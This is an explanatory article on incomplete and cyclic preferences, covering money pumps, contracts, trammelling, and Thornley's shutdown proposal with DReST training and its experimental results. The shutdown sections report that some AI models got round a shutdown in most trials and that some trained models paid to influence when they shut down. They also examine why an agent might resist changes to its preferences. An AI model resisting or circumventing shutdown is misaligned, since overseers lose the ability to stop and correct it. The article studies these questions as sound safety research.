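If both members gave up their vetoes completely, David would lose too much anchovy. Both gain from the randomised contract, whatever their utilities, as long as each ranks pepperoni above mushroom. They can carry it out by tossing a coin when they sign to decide whether David keeps his veto.

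The contract must also be enforceable. As the last two rows show, each member would do even better if the other gave up a veto and it did not, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Separate people or firms need some way to hold each other to the agreement, but a single agent that can rewrite itself may not have this problem.

The method works for any strongly incomplete preferences, provided that both kinds of offer sometimes occur. If accepting every swap would make anchovy more common, John accepts less often, and if it would make anchovy rarer, David does. The chance of anchovy changes continuously with how often they accept, so some rate of acceptance leaves it unchanged. But if nobody ever offers pepperoni in exchange for anchovy, John has to keep his veto too, and the contract achieves nothing. This can happen when a change is irreversible, such as a death.

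Wentworth and Lorell then argue that preferences without strong incompleteness have a utility function. Suppose an agent with such preferences has no strict preference between X and Y, or between Y and Z. It can't strictly prefer X to Z, because it would then be strongly incomplete, with no preference between Y and either of them. We can therefore sort the options into groups with no strict preferences inside them, rank the groups and number them in order. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences without strong incompleteness are stable, because an agent with any others could still sign a profitable contract.

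This does not quite establish Omohundro's prediction. The numbers rank pizzas, not lotteries over pizzas, and an agent with a complete ranking of outcomes can still violate independence. For example, an agent that fills the gaps in its preferences cautiously may not maximise expected utility.

The contract may also leave a gap. If the coin toss lets David keep his veto, the pair ranks anchovy and pepperoni above mushroom but still can't rank them against each other. Among the five pizzas in the example, this gap works like indifference. If a slightly better anchovy pizza became available, the gap would count as strong incompleteness again. The argument therefore applies to almost any gap when the set of options is rich enough.

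### Planning instead of completing

Thornley replies that John and David lose out because they judge each swap separately, not because their preferences are incomplete. The Caprice rule, under which an agent compares whole plans, already rules out vetoing both swaps, since another plan has a higher expected utility for both members. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen similarly says that the contract argument assumes an agent that looks only one step ahead and leaves its default option only for something it strictly prefers.

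The pair has to plan before it knows it has mushroom. After that, swapping to anchovy only exchanges one option for another across a preferential gap, with nothing to gain later. Signing a contract at that stage would not help either, because John would give up his veto and get nothing in return.

This creates a dilemma for the claim that agents will complete their own preferences. A far-sighted agent has no missed gains to recover, and a short-sighted agent has no reason to change because it doesn't know it is missing any. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for their members to ignore the future when trading but consider it when signing. They suggest that a far-sighted designer, evolution or machine learning might set a short-sighted agent's preferences.

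Thornley accepts that this can happen, but it is a different claim from Omohundro's. Designers who want an agent to have gaps can choose not to close them. Training is harder to dismiss, because penalising missed gains could close the gaps even if nobody intended it.

Thornley also argues that even a far-sighted designer may have nothing to gain. Suppose a short-sighted agent will face one of two trees, each with probability 0.5:

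- it can take A, or take B and then have the chance of A+;
- it can take B, or take A and then have the chance of B+.

Taking A is a mistake in one tree, and taking B is a mistake in the other. If the trees are equally likely and the agent picks A with probability p in both, its chance of a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so giving it a fixed preference between A and B doesn't help.

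The example depends on the agent picking A equally often in both trees. Suppose instead that it keeps whatever it has, as John and David do, and starts with A in the first tree and B in the second. It then makes the mistake every time. If the designer makes it rank A+ above B and B above A, it reaches A+ in the first tree and still keeps B in the second. So the designer gains by completing the preferences of an agent that vetoes, but not those of one that picks at random.

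Wentworth's main answer is that the rules that protect agents with gaps seem to require knowing which offers are coming, and agents rarely know this. Thornley responds that an agent can plan with probabilities. Suppose the two-scale agent has A = (4, 0) and can swap it for B = (0, 4), with a 50% chance of a later offer of A+ = (5, 1), which it would accept. Swapping is then a lottery with average ratings of (2.5, 2.5). The agent has a gap between this lottery and A, so it may keep A without choosing anything it considers worse.

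One commenter objected that the agent should swap, because swapping never leads to a worse outcome than A and sometimes leads to a better one. But this reasoning treats gaps as neutral, and Francis and Gustafsson showed that, for gambles, a rule that does this leads to cyclic preferences.

The contract can also fail if John and David don't know what offers to expect, because they need both offer rates to balance it. If anchovy holders are always offered pepperoni, instead of 80% of the time, the same contract lowers the chance of anchovy to 0.45 and David's expected utility from 5 to 4.75. Any agent that knows enough to write the contract could also choose a plan that has the same effect.

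Wentworth's remaining point is that planning takes a lot of computation and memory. An agent with a fixed exchange rate between its scales can evaluate each offer without checking a large tree of plans or remembering what it has turned down. Convenience is therefore a reason for the agent to complete its preferences, and the strength of that reason depends on how demanding its planning would otherwise be.

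### Would the agent resist completion?

Even if nothing makes an agent close its gaps, others might be able to close them easily. Thornley noticed this problem with his own proposal. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to stop anyone from reversing that preference. An agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason to stop anyone from making it prefer X, because it will then choose X over Y, which its present preferences already allow.

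The agent with two scales is justified in this indifference if the fixed weight λ it would adopt on the first scale is strictly between 0 and 1. It would then follow a plan that is best under one of its admissible utility functions, so its present preferences rank no other plan strictly higher. Judged by those preferences, the agent loses nothing from the change, but it also gains nothing, because it could follow the same plan without fixing the weight. Even a small drawback to self-modification would therefore deter it, unless the fixed weight also saved it some effort.

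Tim L. Williamson argues that agents with gaps will often want to keep them, because closing a gap leads to choices between other options that look bad from the agent's present perspective. Thornley was not convinced by the short version of this argument. A completion keeps every strict preference the agent has, so it can never make the agent choose whichever of two options it now prefers less.

But the agent has a reason to resist if it can't control how its gaps will close. Suppose it expects to choose among A, B and C = (3, 3), and someone is about to set its weight on the first scale to 0.2 or 0.8 at random. With a weight of 0.2, B has a utility of 3.2 and C has 3, so the agent will choose B. With a weight of 0.8, it will choose A for the same reason. Although either completion alone would be harmless, the random choice between them gives the agent an even chance of A or B, with average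 ratings of (2, 2). It strictly prefers C, which it could choose if it kept its gaps.

Thornley has also considered training agents to value keeping their current pattern of preferences for its own sake, but he says he would not want to rely on this.

### Trammelling

An agent that never modifies itself might still lose its preference gaps in practice. The rules that protect it from sure losses make its later choices depend on its earlier ones, so after enough choices it might act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this worry trammelling. Thornley thinks the process would finish only after a very wide range of choices, if at all.

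Whether trammelling happens depends on what the agent foresees. Petersen argues that it doesn't happen if the agent knows all its possible future choices, or at least their probabilities. The agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start and then carries it out. Petersen's example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it has not acquired a preference for hay. Any choice it faces after reaching the hay was already part of its plan.

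Choices that the agent had not considered are different. Suppose it expects only one choice, between A+ and B, and takes B. Someone then unexpectedly offers to swap B for A. Petersen's stricter rule for unexpected choices requires the agent to keep B, because it knew it could have had A+. Although the agent had a preferential gap between A and B, only B is now permissible.

Petersen proves that this effect has limits when choices involve no chance events. If the unexpected choices only involve options the agent already knew about, there is no trammelling. If new options appear and preferences are transitive, the agent can still choose freely among any available options that have gaps between them and are not strictly worse than any other option. If we can also divide the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options within a class but none from different classes, the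 agent always remains free to choose among the best options of the different classes.

The agent with two scales does not have such classes, because it can compare an outcome rated (5, 4) with both A and B but can't compare A with B. The result for classes therefore fits some kinds of incompleteness much better than others.

Wentworth objects that Petersen's argument about foreseen choices only moves the trammelling to the start. If the agent selects a plan at once and then acts like a utility maximiser, it doesn't matter that another plan was also permissible. Petersen replies that no complete ranking describes what the agent is disposed to do. Let B+ = (1, 5). From A+, A and B, the agent may choose either A+ or B. A complete ranking that allowed both would have to rank them equally, so an agent with that ranking would have to choose B+ from A+, B and B+. The agent with gaps in its preferences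 may still choose A+.

This reply shows that the gaps still exist, because they would affect a fresh choice. It is less effective against Wentworth's practical concern, which is about how an agent acts over a single life. Whatever choices the agent makes in that life, some utility maximiser could have made the same ones. To detect a gap, we have to ask whether the agent would have given anything up to change one outcome into the other.

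### Gaps and shutdown

This question matters most for proposals to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. Thornley wants agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

His 2024 theorem shows why this is difficult. Suppose an agent can leave the button alone, make pressing less likely or make it more likely. Suppose also that its preferences are transitive and satisfy some fairly weak conditions on lotteries, and that it cares about the results of its actions but not about whether it tampered with the button. If the agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, it will try to prevent the pressing, and if it has the opposite preference, it will try to get the button pressed.

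With complete preferences, the agent can avoid both only if it is exactly indifferent, and a small improvement to one option ends that indifference. For example, if an agent that collects coins is indifferent between 3 coins with early shutdown and 10 with late shutdown, it strictly prefers 11 with late shutdown to the 3 with early shutdown. A preferential gap can remain after such an improvement.

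*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the needed agent as one that will not trade either outcome for the other. It suggests that a one-dimensional reward signal presumably cannot encourage this, and that incomplete preferences tend to become complete.

Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the agent's whole course of action and its results, up to shutdown. The agent can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but has a gap between any two of different lengths. If it can rank all trajectories of the same length, the trajectories of each length form a class of the kind in Petersen's theorem, so there is always some choice between lengths that trammelling cannot settle.

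POST alone does not rule out paying to make early shutdown less likely. Suppose that early shutdown has a probability of 0.5, and that the agent gets 3 coins if it happens and 10 if it doesn't. For one coin, the agent can reduce the probability to 0.1. If the agent has a multi-utility representation, paying has higher expected utility under some of its utility functions, which value coins much more after late shutdown than after early shutdown, and lower expected utility under others. The agent therefore has a preferential gap between paying and not paying, so it may pay.

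Thornley therefore needs a stronger condition, called Neutrality. *Towards Shutdownable Agents Generalizing Stochastic Choice* defines a neutral agent as one that never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that POST and some other conditions imply a version called Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility as if it could not affect the probability of each length. In the example, it compares 2 coins with 3 if shutdown is early, and 9 with 10 if shutdown is late, so it refuses to pay.

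This gives Thornley an answer to both trammelling and self-modification. Closing gaps in an agent's preferences does not overturn its strict preferences, and a neutral agent strictly prefers not to pay. Such an agent may even be unable to become an expected utility maximiser without reversing a strict preference. Suppose it can get 0, 1, 2 or 3 coins at each length, and it strictly prefers one lottery to another whenever the first does better at both lengths, however likely each lottery makes each length, as long as both lengths remain possible. Suppose a utility function u agreed with these preferences.

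1. The agent prefers 1 coin early or 3 late to 0 early or 2 late, even when early shutdown is almost certain in the first lottery and almost impossible in the second. So u(1 early) is at least u(2 late).
2. By the same reasoning with the lengths exchanged, u(1 late) is at least u(2 early).
3. But u(2 late) > u(1 late) and u(2 early) > u(1 early). Combining these gives u(1 early) > u(1 early), which is impossible.

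The agent would therefore have an ordinary reason to resist becoming an expected utility maximiser. But this protection depends on its preferences over lotteries, which violate independence, as well as on its preferential gaps. It also covers only choices in which early and late shutdown both remain possible. If the agent could make late shutdown certain, a newly acquired preference for late shutdown could affect what it did.

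In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the drawbacks of neutrality are too great. Suppose an agent collects coins for two steps, but can press a button that gives it three more steps. A neutral agent trained to randomise between lengths presses the button only sometimes, however many coins the extra time would bring. This drawback is hard to separate from the benefit, because an agent that doesn't value extra time won't secure it even when we would want it to.

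Thorstad also questions whether the theorem shows that neutrality is needed, since the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to comply once it receives one. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. This is a good objection if the agent cares about people's wishes, but Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if training has failed to make it care.

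Giving up continuity instead of completeness might avoid the problem of indifference to completion. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a useful robot's preference about shutdown must depend on what its user has told it to do. It represents the robot's preferences with lexicographic utilities, which can make one consideration infinitely more important than another. If following a shutdown instruction comes first, the robot strictly prefers to comply and so has a reason to keep that preference. It would have the same reason to keep a first priority that was mistaken, so the mistake would be equally hard to correct.

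Researchers are also testing whether existing AI agents stop when asked. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and lets each agent check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop. Such tests can reveal resistance, but passing them doesn't show that an agent has a preferential gap, because an agent that has complete preferences and wants to obey would also pass.

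### Repairing cycles

Omohundro's prediction is better supported for agents with strict cycles, because the money pumps against them are forcing. But no complete and transitive ranking preserves all the strict preferences in a cycle, so the agent has to give up at least one of them. If X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z and Z ≻ X, the only such ranking that reverses none of these preferences ranks all three options equally, which removes all three strict preferences.

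The agent may not be able to tell from its present preferences which one to drop. In the pump that charges its fee first, the agent has X and can pay a fee to keep it, swap it for Y, or swap it for Z. If it doesn't change its preferences, it pays the fee. It can change them in three ways by reversing just one preference.

| Preference reversed | New ranking, best first | What the agent ends up with |
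|---|---|---|
| Z over X | X, Y, Z | X |
| X over Y | Y, Z, X | Y |
| Y over Z | Z, X, Y | Z |

Before the repair, the agent prefers ending up with X to ending up with Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Its preferences over the repairs therefore form the same cycle as its preferences over the options. It can see that it would be better off keeping X without paying than paying to keep it, but whichever repair it considers, it strictly prefers another.

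An agent with an SSB function can avoid this problem by choosing a repair at random. If the three preferences are equally strong, an equal chance of each repair is unbeaten. Randomizing does not help an agent with majority-rule preferences that satisfy independence, because it has no best lottery.

Preferences outside the cycle can help decide which preference to reverse. A natural principle is to reverse as little as possible, counting either the number of reversals or their total strength. Suppose the 100 delegates choosing among four budget proposals prefer A to B by 40, and prefer B to C and C to A by 10 each. The cycle alone does not determine whether to reverse the preference for B over C or the one for C over A. But D also beats B by 10, while A and C both beat D by 80. If the group reverses only its preference for B over C, the result is the transitive ranking C, A, D, B. If it reverses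 the preference for C over A instead, B, C and D still form a cycle, so the group must make another reversal. Reversing as little as possible therefore selects C, A, D, B.

A different rule, which ranks the proposals by their average margins, gives a different order: A, C, B, D. This reverses three of the group's preferences, each held by a margin of 10, but it gives weight to A's large victory over B. Neither rule follows from the original preferences, so an agent would need some further reason to use either one.

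An agent may also be surer of some preferences than others. In the framework of *Preference Structures*, the repair should keep the comparisons the agent is sure about and revise only its other picks. Suppose the two-scale agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, where C = (3, 3). It is not sure of any of these picks, but it is sure that it prefers C to an even chance of A or B, which averages (2, 2). No expected utility function that keeps this preference can rank C below both A and B, so the agent can adopt the ranking C, A, B or the ranking B, C, A, but not the ranking A, B, C.

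The coffee drinker has no strict cycle, so a smaller change is enough. Ranking the cups by sugar content breaks the ties and keeps every strict preference. The drinker could make this change after buying a set of scales, without deciding that any of the old strict preferences was wrong.

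## Do people and AI systems have such preferences?

Experimenters infer preferences from choices, but the most common kind of experiment cannot reveal a gap in those preferences because participants must pick one of two options. The two-scale agent would have to pick A or B, and its answer would look like a preference.

Cycles carry the opposite risk, because random error can produce them. Suppose someone ranks X first, Y second and Z third, but answers wrongly 10% of the time when asked to compare each pair. Their three answers form a cycle if only the answer about X and Z is wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, or if only that answer is right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. This person would therefore appear to have cyclic preferences 9% of the time despite having transitive ones, compared with 25% for someone who tosses a coin for every answer.

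### Separating preferences from noise

Sweetening can help to distinguish preferential gaps from indifference. If someone picks A about half the time and B the other half, the experimenter can add a small bonus to A, making A+, and see whether the person still splits evenly between A+ and B. The experimenter also has to check that the person reliably picks A+ over A, since an indifferent person would also keep splitting evenly if the bonus were too small to notice.

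Another test lets participants postpone the choice or leave it to a coin, sometimes for a fee. An expected utility maximiser never pays to postpone if waiting brings no new information, and never pays for a coin toss, because a toss between two options is never better than both of them. Paying is therefore evidence against expected utility, but not necessarily evidence that preferences are incomplete. The cautious maxmin agent, for example, has complete preferences but values a coin toss between the rain ticket and the dry-weather ticket above either ticket.

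Experimenters test for cycles by asking the same questions many times, so they need a statistical account of why the answers vary. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, counted a person as preferring X to Y if they picked X more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, also picks X over Z at least half the time.

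Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person can violate this condition without ever having intransitive preferences. In their example, a student repeatedly offers a professor a choice between two of three meeting places, and the professor picks whichever is closer to where she is teaching that day. Her order is X, Y, Z on Mondays, Y, Z, X on Wednesdays and Z, X, Y on Fridays. Overall, she picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X two-thirds of the time each. Majority rule can produce the same cycle when three voters hold these three orders.

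Regenwetter and colleagues use a mixture model instead. Each answer comes from some complete and transitive ranking without ties, but the ranking may change from one answer to the next. If P(X, Y) is the probability of picking X over Y, the model implies that

P(X, Y) + P(Y, Z) − P(X, Z) ≤ 1.

Any ranking that puts X above Y and Y above Z also puts X above Z. So if each of the first two preferences holds 90% of the time, both hold at least 80% of the time, and the person must pick X over Z at least that often. Someone who did so only 70% of the time would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the mixture model. The professor violates weak stochastic transitivity but satisfies the mixture model, since her probabilities give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, and the model requires this sum to be at most 1. For up to five options, these inequalities are all that the model implies about forced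 choices.

### Cycles in people

Tversky designed five gambles to produce cycles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble's prize as a number, but its chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and pick the larger prize. When the gambles were far apart in the list, he expected these same participants to pick the one with the higher chance of winning.

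He first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each compared every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six of them violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction he had predicted, and he judged the violations statistically significant for five. One student picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but picked a over e only 15% of the time. Another said in an interview that he went by the prize when the gambles were close and by the probability when they were not. He did not think this might make his choices intransitive, but he was not sure.

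In a second experiment, Tversky selected 15 students from a group of 36 and had them choose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. About 31% of the triples were intransitive, compared with the 20% he expected from noise under weak stochastic transitivity. When one participant saw his own cycles, he said he must have made a mistake, but then called the rule that produces them a reasonable way to choose.

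The statistical evidence from the gambles is weaker than it looks. Iverson and Falmagne found in 1985 that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant under a corrected test. Regenwetter and colleagues later tested the mixture model on the same data, and only one of the eight students violated it significantly. The student who rarely picked a over e did not. This student picked a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time, so under the model they should pick a over e at least 30% of the time, or six times out of 20. They did so three times (15%), but chance could easily account for their results as a whole (p = 0.34).

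Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled answers from many participants. Twelve violated the mixture model, but only four did so significantly, which is about what a 5% error rate would produce. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students, adding one set of gambles with equal expected values and another with prizes such as films and coffee. Of the 54 resulting data sets, two violated the model significantly, and both came from the same student. In simulations, their test rejected the model for 77% of randomly generated alternatives, so it would probably have detected large violations.

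Counting cycles alone would have given a different impression. One of that student's two data sets contained 29 cyclic triples, but 12 data sets that did not significantly violate the model contained more than that.

For the kinds of gambles that Tversky used, then, little intransitivity remains once we allow for noise. This does not refute his claim, which was that reliable cycles were possible, not that they were common. The mixture model can also fit the choices of someone whose preferences are never transitive. Suppose a person's preferences form the cycle X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z, Z ≻ X half the time and the reverse cycle the other half. They pick each option half the time in every pair, which satisfies all the inequalities. The test can therefore show that changing transitive preferences are enough to explain the data, but not that people have them.

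Choice frequencies alone cannot settle cases like this, so some economists look for other evidence. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses decision times to try to separate cyclic preferences from noise. People tend to decide more slowly when two options are close in value. If someone picks X over Y only slightly more than half the time, the speed of their answers can help show whether the majority reflects a preference or errors in one direction.

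Other gambles may produce more cycles. The simplest SSB agent prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give the better prize, and this relation is not transitive. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used this fact to build their lotteries. In their experiment, a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered explanations that combine transitive preferences with noise. By contrast, a test designed for regret theory and similar theories found few cycles, and random error could explain those.

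Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's gambles. They fit a model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time, and find that many individuals violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way the model predicts. The mixture model could explain some of these violations, but the attribute model also explains why they occur in one direction, and it matches what Tversky's student said he was doing.

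### Gaps in people

Regenwetter and colleagues recommend that experimenters stop forcing participants to choose, because doing so builds completeness into the data.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, looked for gaps in preferences that arise when people do not know the probabilities. In their first experiment, about half the participants made choices that no theory assuming both complete preferences and certainty independence could explain. Certainty independence is a weaker form of independence that applies only when the third lottery in the mixture is a sure result. The maxmin rule satisfies it, because mixing an act with a sure sum provides no hedge. Filling gaps cautiously with the maxmin rule therefore cannot explain these participants' choices.

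A complete theory without certainty independence could still explain the first experiment's result, so Cettolin and Riedl designed a second experiment to distinguish such theories from theories of incomplete preferences. About half the participants behaved as a generalisation of Bewley's model predicts. According to *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, mistakes, distorted perceptions of probability and intransitive indifference cannot explain this behaviour. Ruling out intransitive indifference matters most here, because it can look like a gap in preferences in the sweetening test. The pattern also persisted when they changed the prize of the option with unknown probabilities.

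*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* describes a more direct method, in which participants rank lotteries and can say when they are unable to. The experimenters use the rankings to estimate each person's preferences, then pay the person based on the choices those preferences imply in questions the person was never asked, which gives participants a reason to rank carefully. About 40% of participants report incomplete preferences, though each does so infrequently.

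The two experiments point to different sources of incompleteness. In Bewley's model, gaps in preferences come from unsettled beliefs. But in the ranking experiment, people with precise beliefs had about as many gaps as people with imprecise ones, and gaps were about as common when the probabilities were known, which suggests that unsettled tastes were the cause. Both explanations may be right, since Cettolin and Riedl deliberately left some probabilities unknown. A sizeable minority of people seem to have some gaps, but there is much less evidence for stable cycles.

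### Preferences of language models

Researchers can cheaply ask a language model thousands of questions without showing it its earlier answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether more capable models have more coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and presented pairs of them to 23 models. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

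They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of picking x over y is

Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model predicts that a language model will pick x more than half the time exactly when x has the higher average utility. If it fits well, the majority choices are therefore close to transitive.

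Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fitted the preferences of larger AI models better than those of smaller ones. As models became more capable, their preferences among three randomly selected outcomes were also less likely to form a cycle. The probability fell to below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% if coin tosses decided each preference. The utilities fitted to lotteries also came closer to the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities, as expected utility theory requires.

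The low rate of cycles is good evidence that these models' answers are mostly transitive over this set of outcomes. It is weaker evidence that their answers would be transitive in the kinds of cases where people's preferences form cycles. Tversky had to choose his gambles carefully, with small differences that favored opposite choices, and three outcomes drawn at random from 500 varied descriptions will seldom differ in that way.

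The evidence for completeness is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's preferences as more complete if the model is more decisive and answers more consistently when the options swap places. But an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes has complete preferences about them, so becoming less indifferent does not make preferences more complete. A decisive agent can also have gaps in its preferences. If the two-scale agent had to answer and settled every gap by the first scale, its answers would be perfectly decisive and transitive, but its preferences would still be just as incomplete.

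If the agent answered at random across a gap, its answers would split evenly and count as a tie in the experiment. A model that always picked the first option would get the same result, because each option comes first in one of the two orders. The method therefore cannot identify a gap from any single pair.

A suitable group of outcomes could reveal an incomplete preference. Let A+ and B+ be slightly better versions of A and B. Suppose an AI system nearly always picks A+ over A and B+ over B, but splits evenly between A+ and B and between B+ and A. In a Thurstonian model, the even splits require equal average utilities, so μ(A+) = μ(B) and μ(B+) = μ(A). If A+ has a higher average utility than A, then B must have a higher one than B+, which contradicts the system's choice of B+ over B. No Thurstonian model can fit this pattern, whatever the variances are. A good overall fit does not rule out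 the pattern, because such groups may make up a tiny fraction of all the comparisons.

The assumption of completeness affects other results in the paper. Mazeika and colleagues use fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates, and report that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. A fitted utility function always yields such a rate, even for an agent that has no definite rate. To test whether a model has one, an experimenter could vary the numbers of lives and check whether its answers switch at a clear point or stay mixed over a wide range.

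A model's stated preferences may also differ from what it does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

Behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding a line to the prompt telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, though only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test, Google DeepMind researchers explained to three leading models how to comply, and the resistance disappeared.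 For most of these models, the original behaviour seems to reflect how they understood their instructions more than a settled preference for staying on.

### Training agents to have gaps

Thornley's shutdown proposal requires agents with preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths. He and his colleagues try to train agents to have these gaps using a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), which gives an agent less reward for choosing the same length repeatedly.

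A simplified version shows why this leads to random choice. Suppose an agent plays two rounds and can't remember the first when it plays the second. In each round it picks a short or a long trajectory, and it earns 1 for doing as well as possible given the length. If it picks the same length twice, the second reward is only ½. An agent that picks the long trajectory with probability p repeats itself with probability p² + (1 − p)², so its expected total is

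2 − ½[p² + (1 − p)²].

This is 1.5 if the agent always picks the same length and reaches its maximum of 1.75 at p = ½. If a coin is added to the long trajectory, the agent must collect it whenever it picks that trajectory. But the extra coin does not change the best p, because the reward depends on how well the agent does given the length, not on the number of coins. The agent's choices therefore pass the sweetening test, whereas an indifferent agent would switch to the long trajectory every time.

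In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. (2025) trained simple agents this way in gridworlds, small grids that an agent moves around. The agents learned to choose randomly between lengths and to pursue their goals effectively at each length. Training can therefore produce the pattern of choice that a gap would explain, but these results don't show that such an agent has anything like the two-scale agent's reasons for it.

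In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to more capable reinforcement learning agents and to language models. In test environments they had not seen in training, agents trained with DReST pursued their goals 11% or 17% more effectively than ordinary agents, depending on the learning algorithm. Randomising between lengths therefore did not make them worse at using whichever length they picked.

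On 7 October 2026, an update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported that the order of the options had partly caused some of the earlier language model results. The researchers repeated the experiments with four larger models (Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b), randomising the order and letting the models reason before answering. The new models again chose randomly between lengths and performed well at each length in unfamiliar contexts.

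A harder test is whether a model will give something up to influence when it shuts down. A gap in its preferences alone allows this, but Thornley's neutrality condition rules it out. In the version before the correction, Cullen and colleagues offered their models this choice, which was not part of the training.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
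| Average probability of paying | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The two measures give very different results. After training, a model that always took its most likely option would almost never pay, but one that picked options according to their probabilities, as language models often do, would still pay in more than a fifth of cases. These models were therefore at best partly neutral, and the order of the options may have affected the figures.

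A model that performs well in new contexts could still lose its preferential gap through further training. An ordinary reward for completed work is usually higher on longer trajectories, because they leave more time to work. If developers later trained a DReST model on such a reward, each update would favour the longer option, and the model could learn to pick it every time. Training would then close the gap without any choice by the model to do so, or anything like the contract between John and David.
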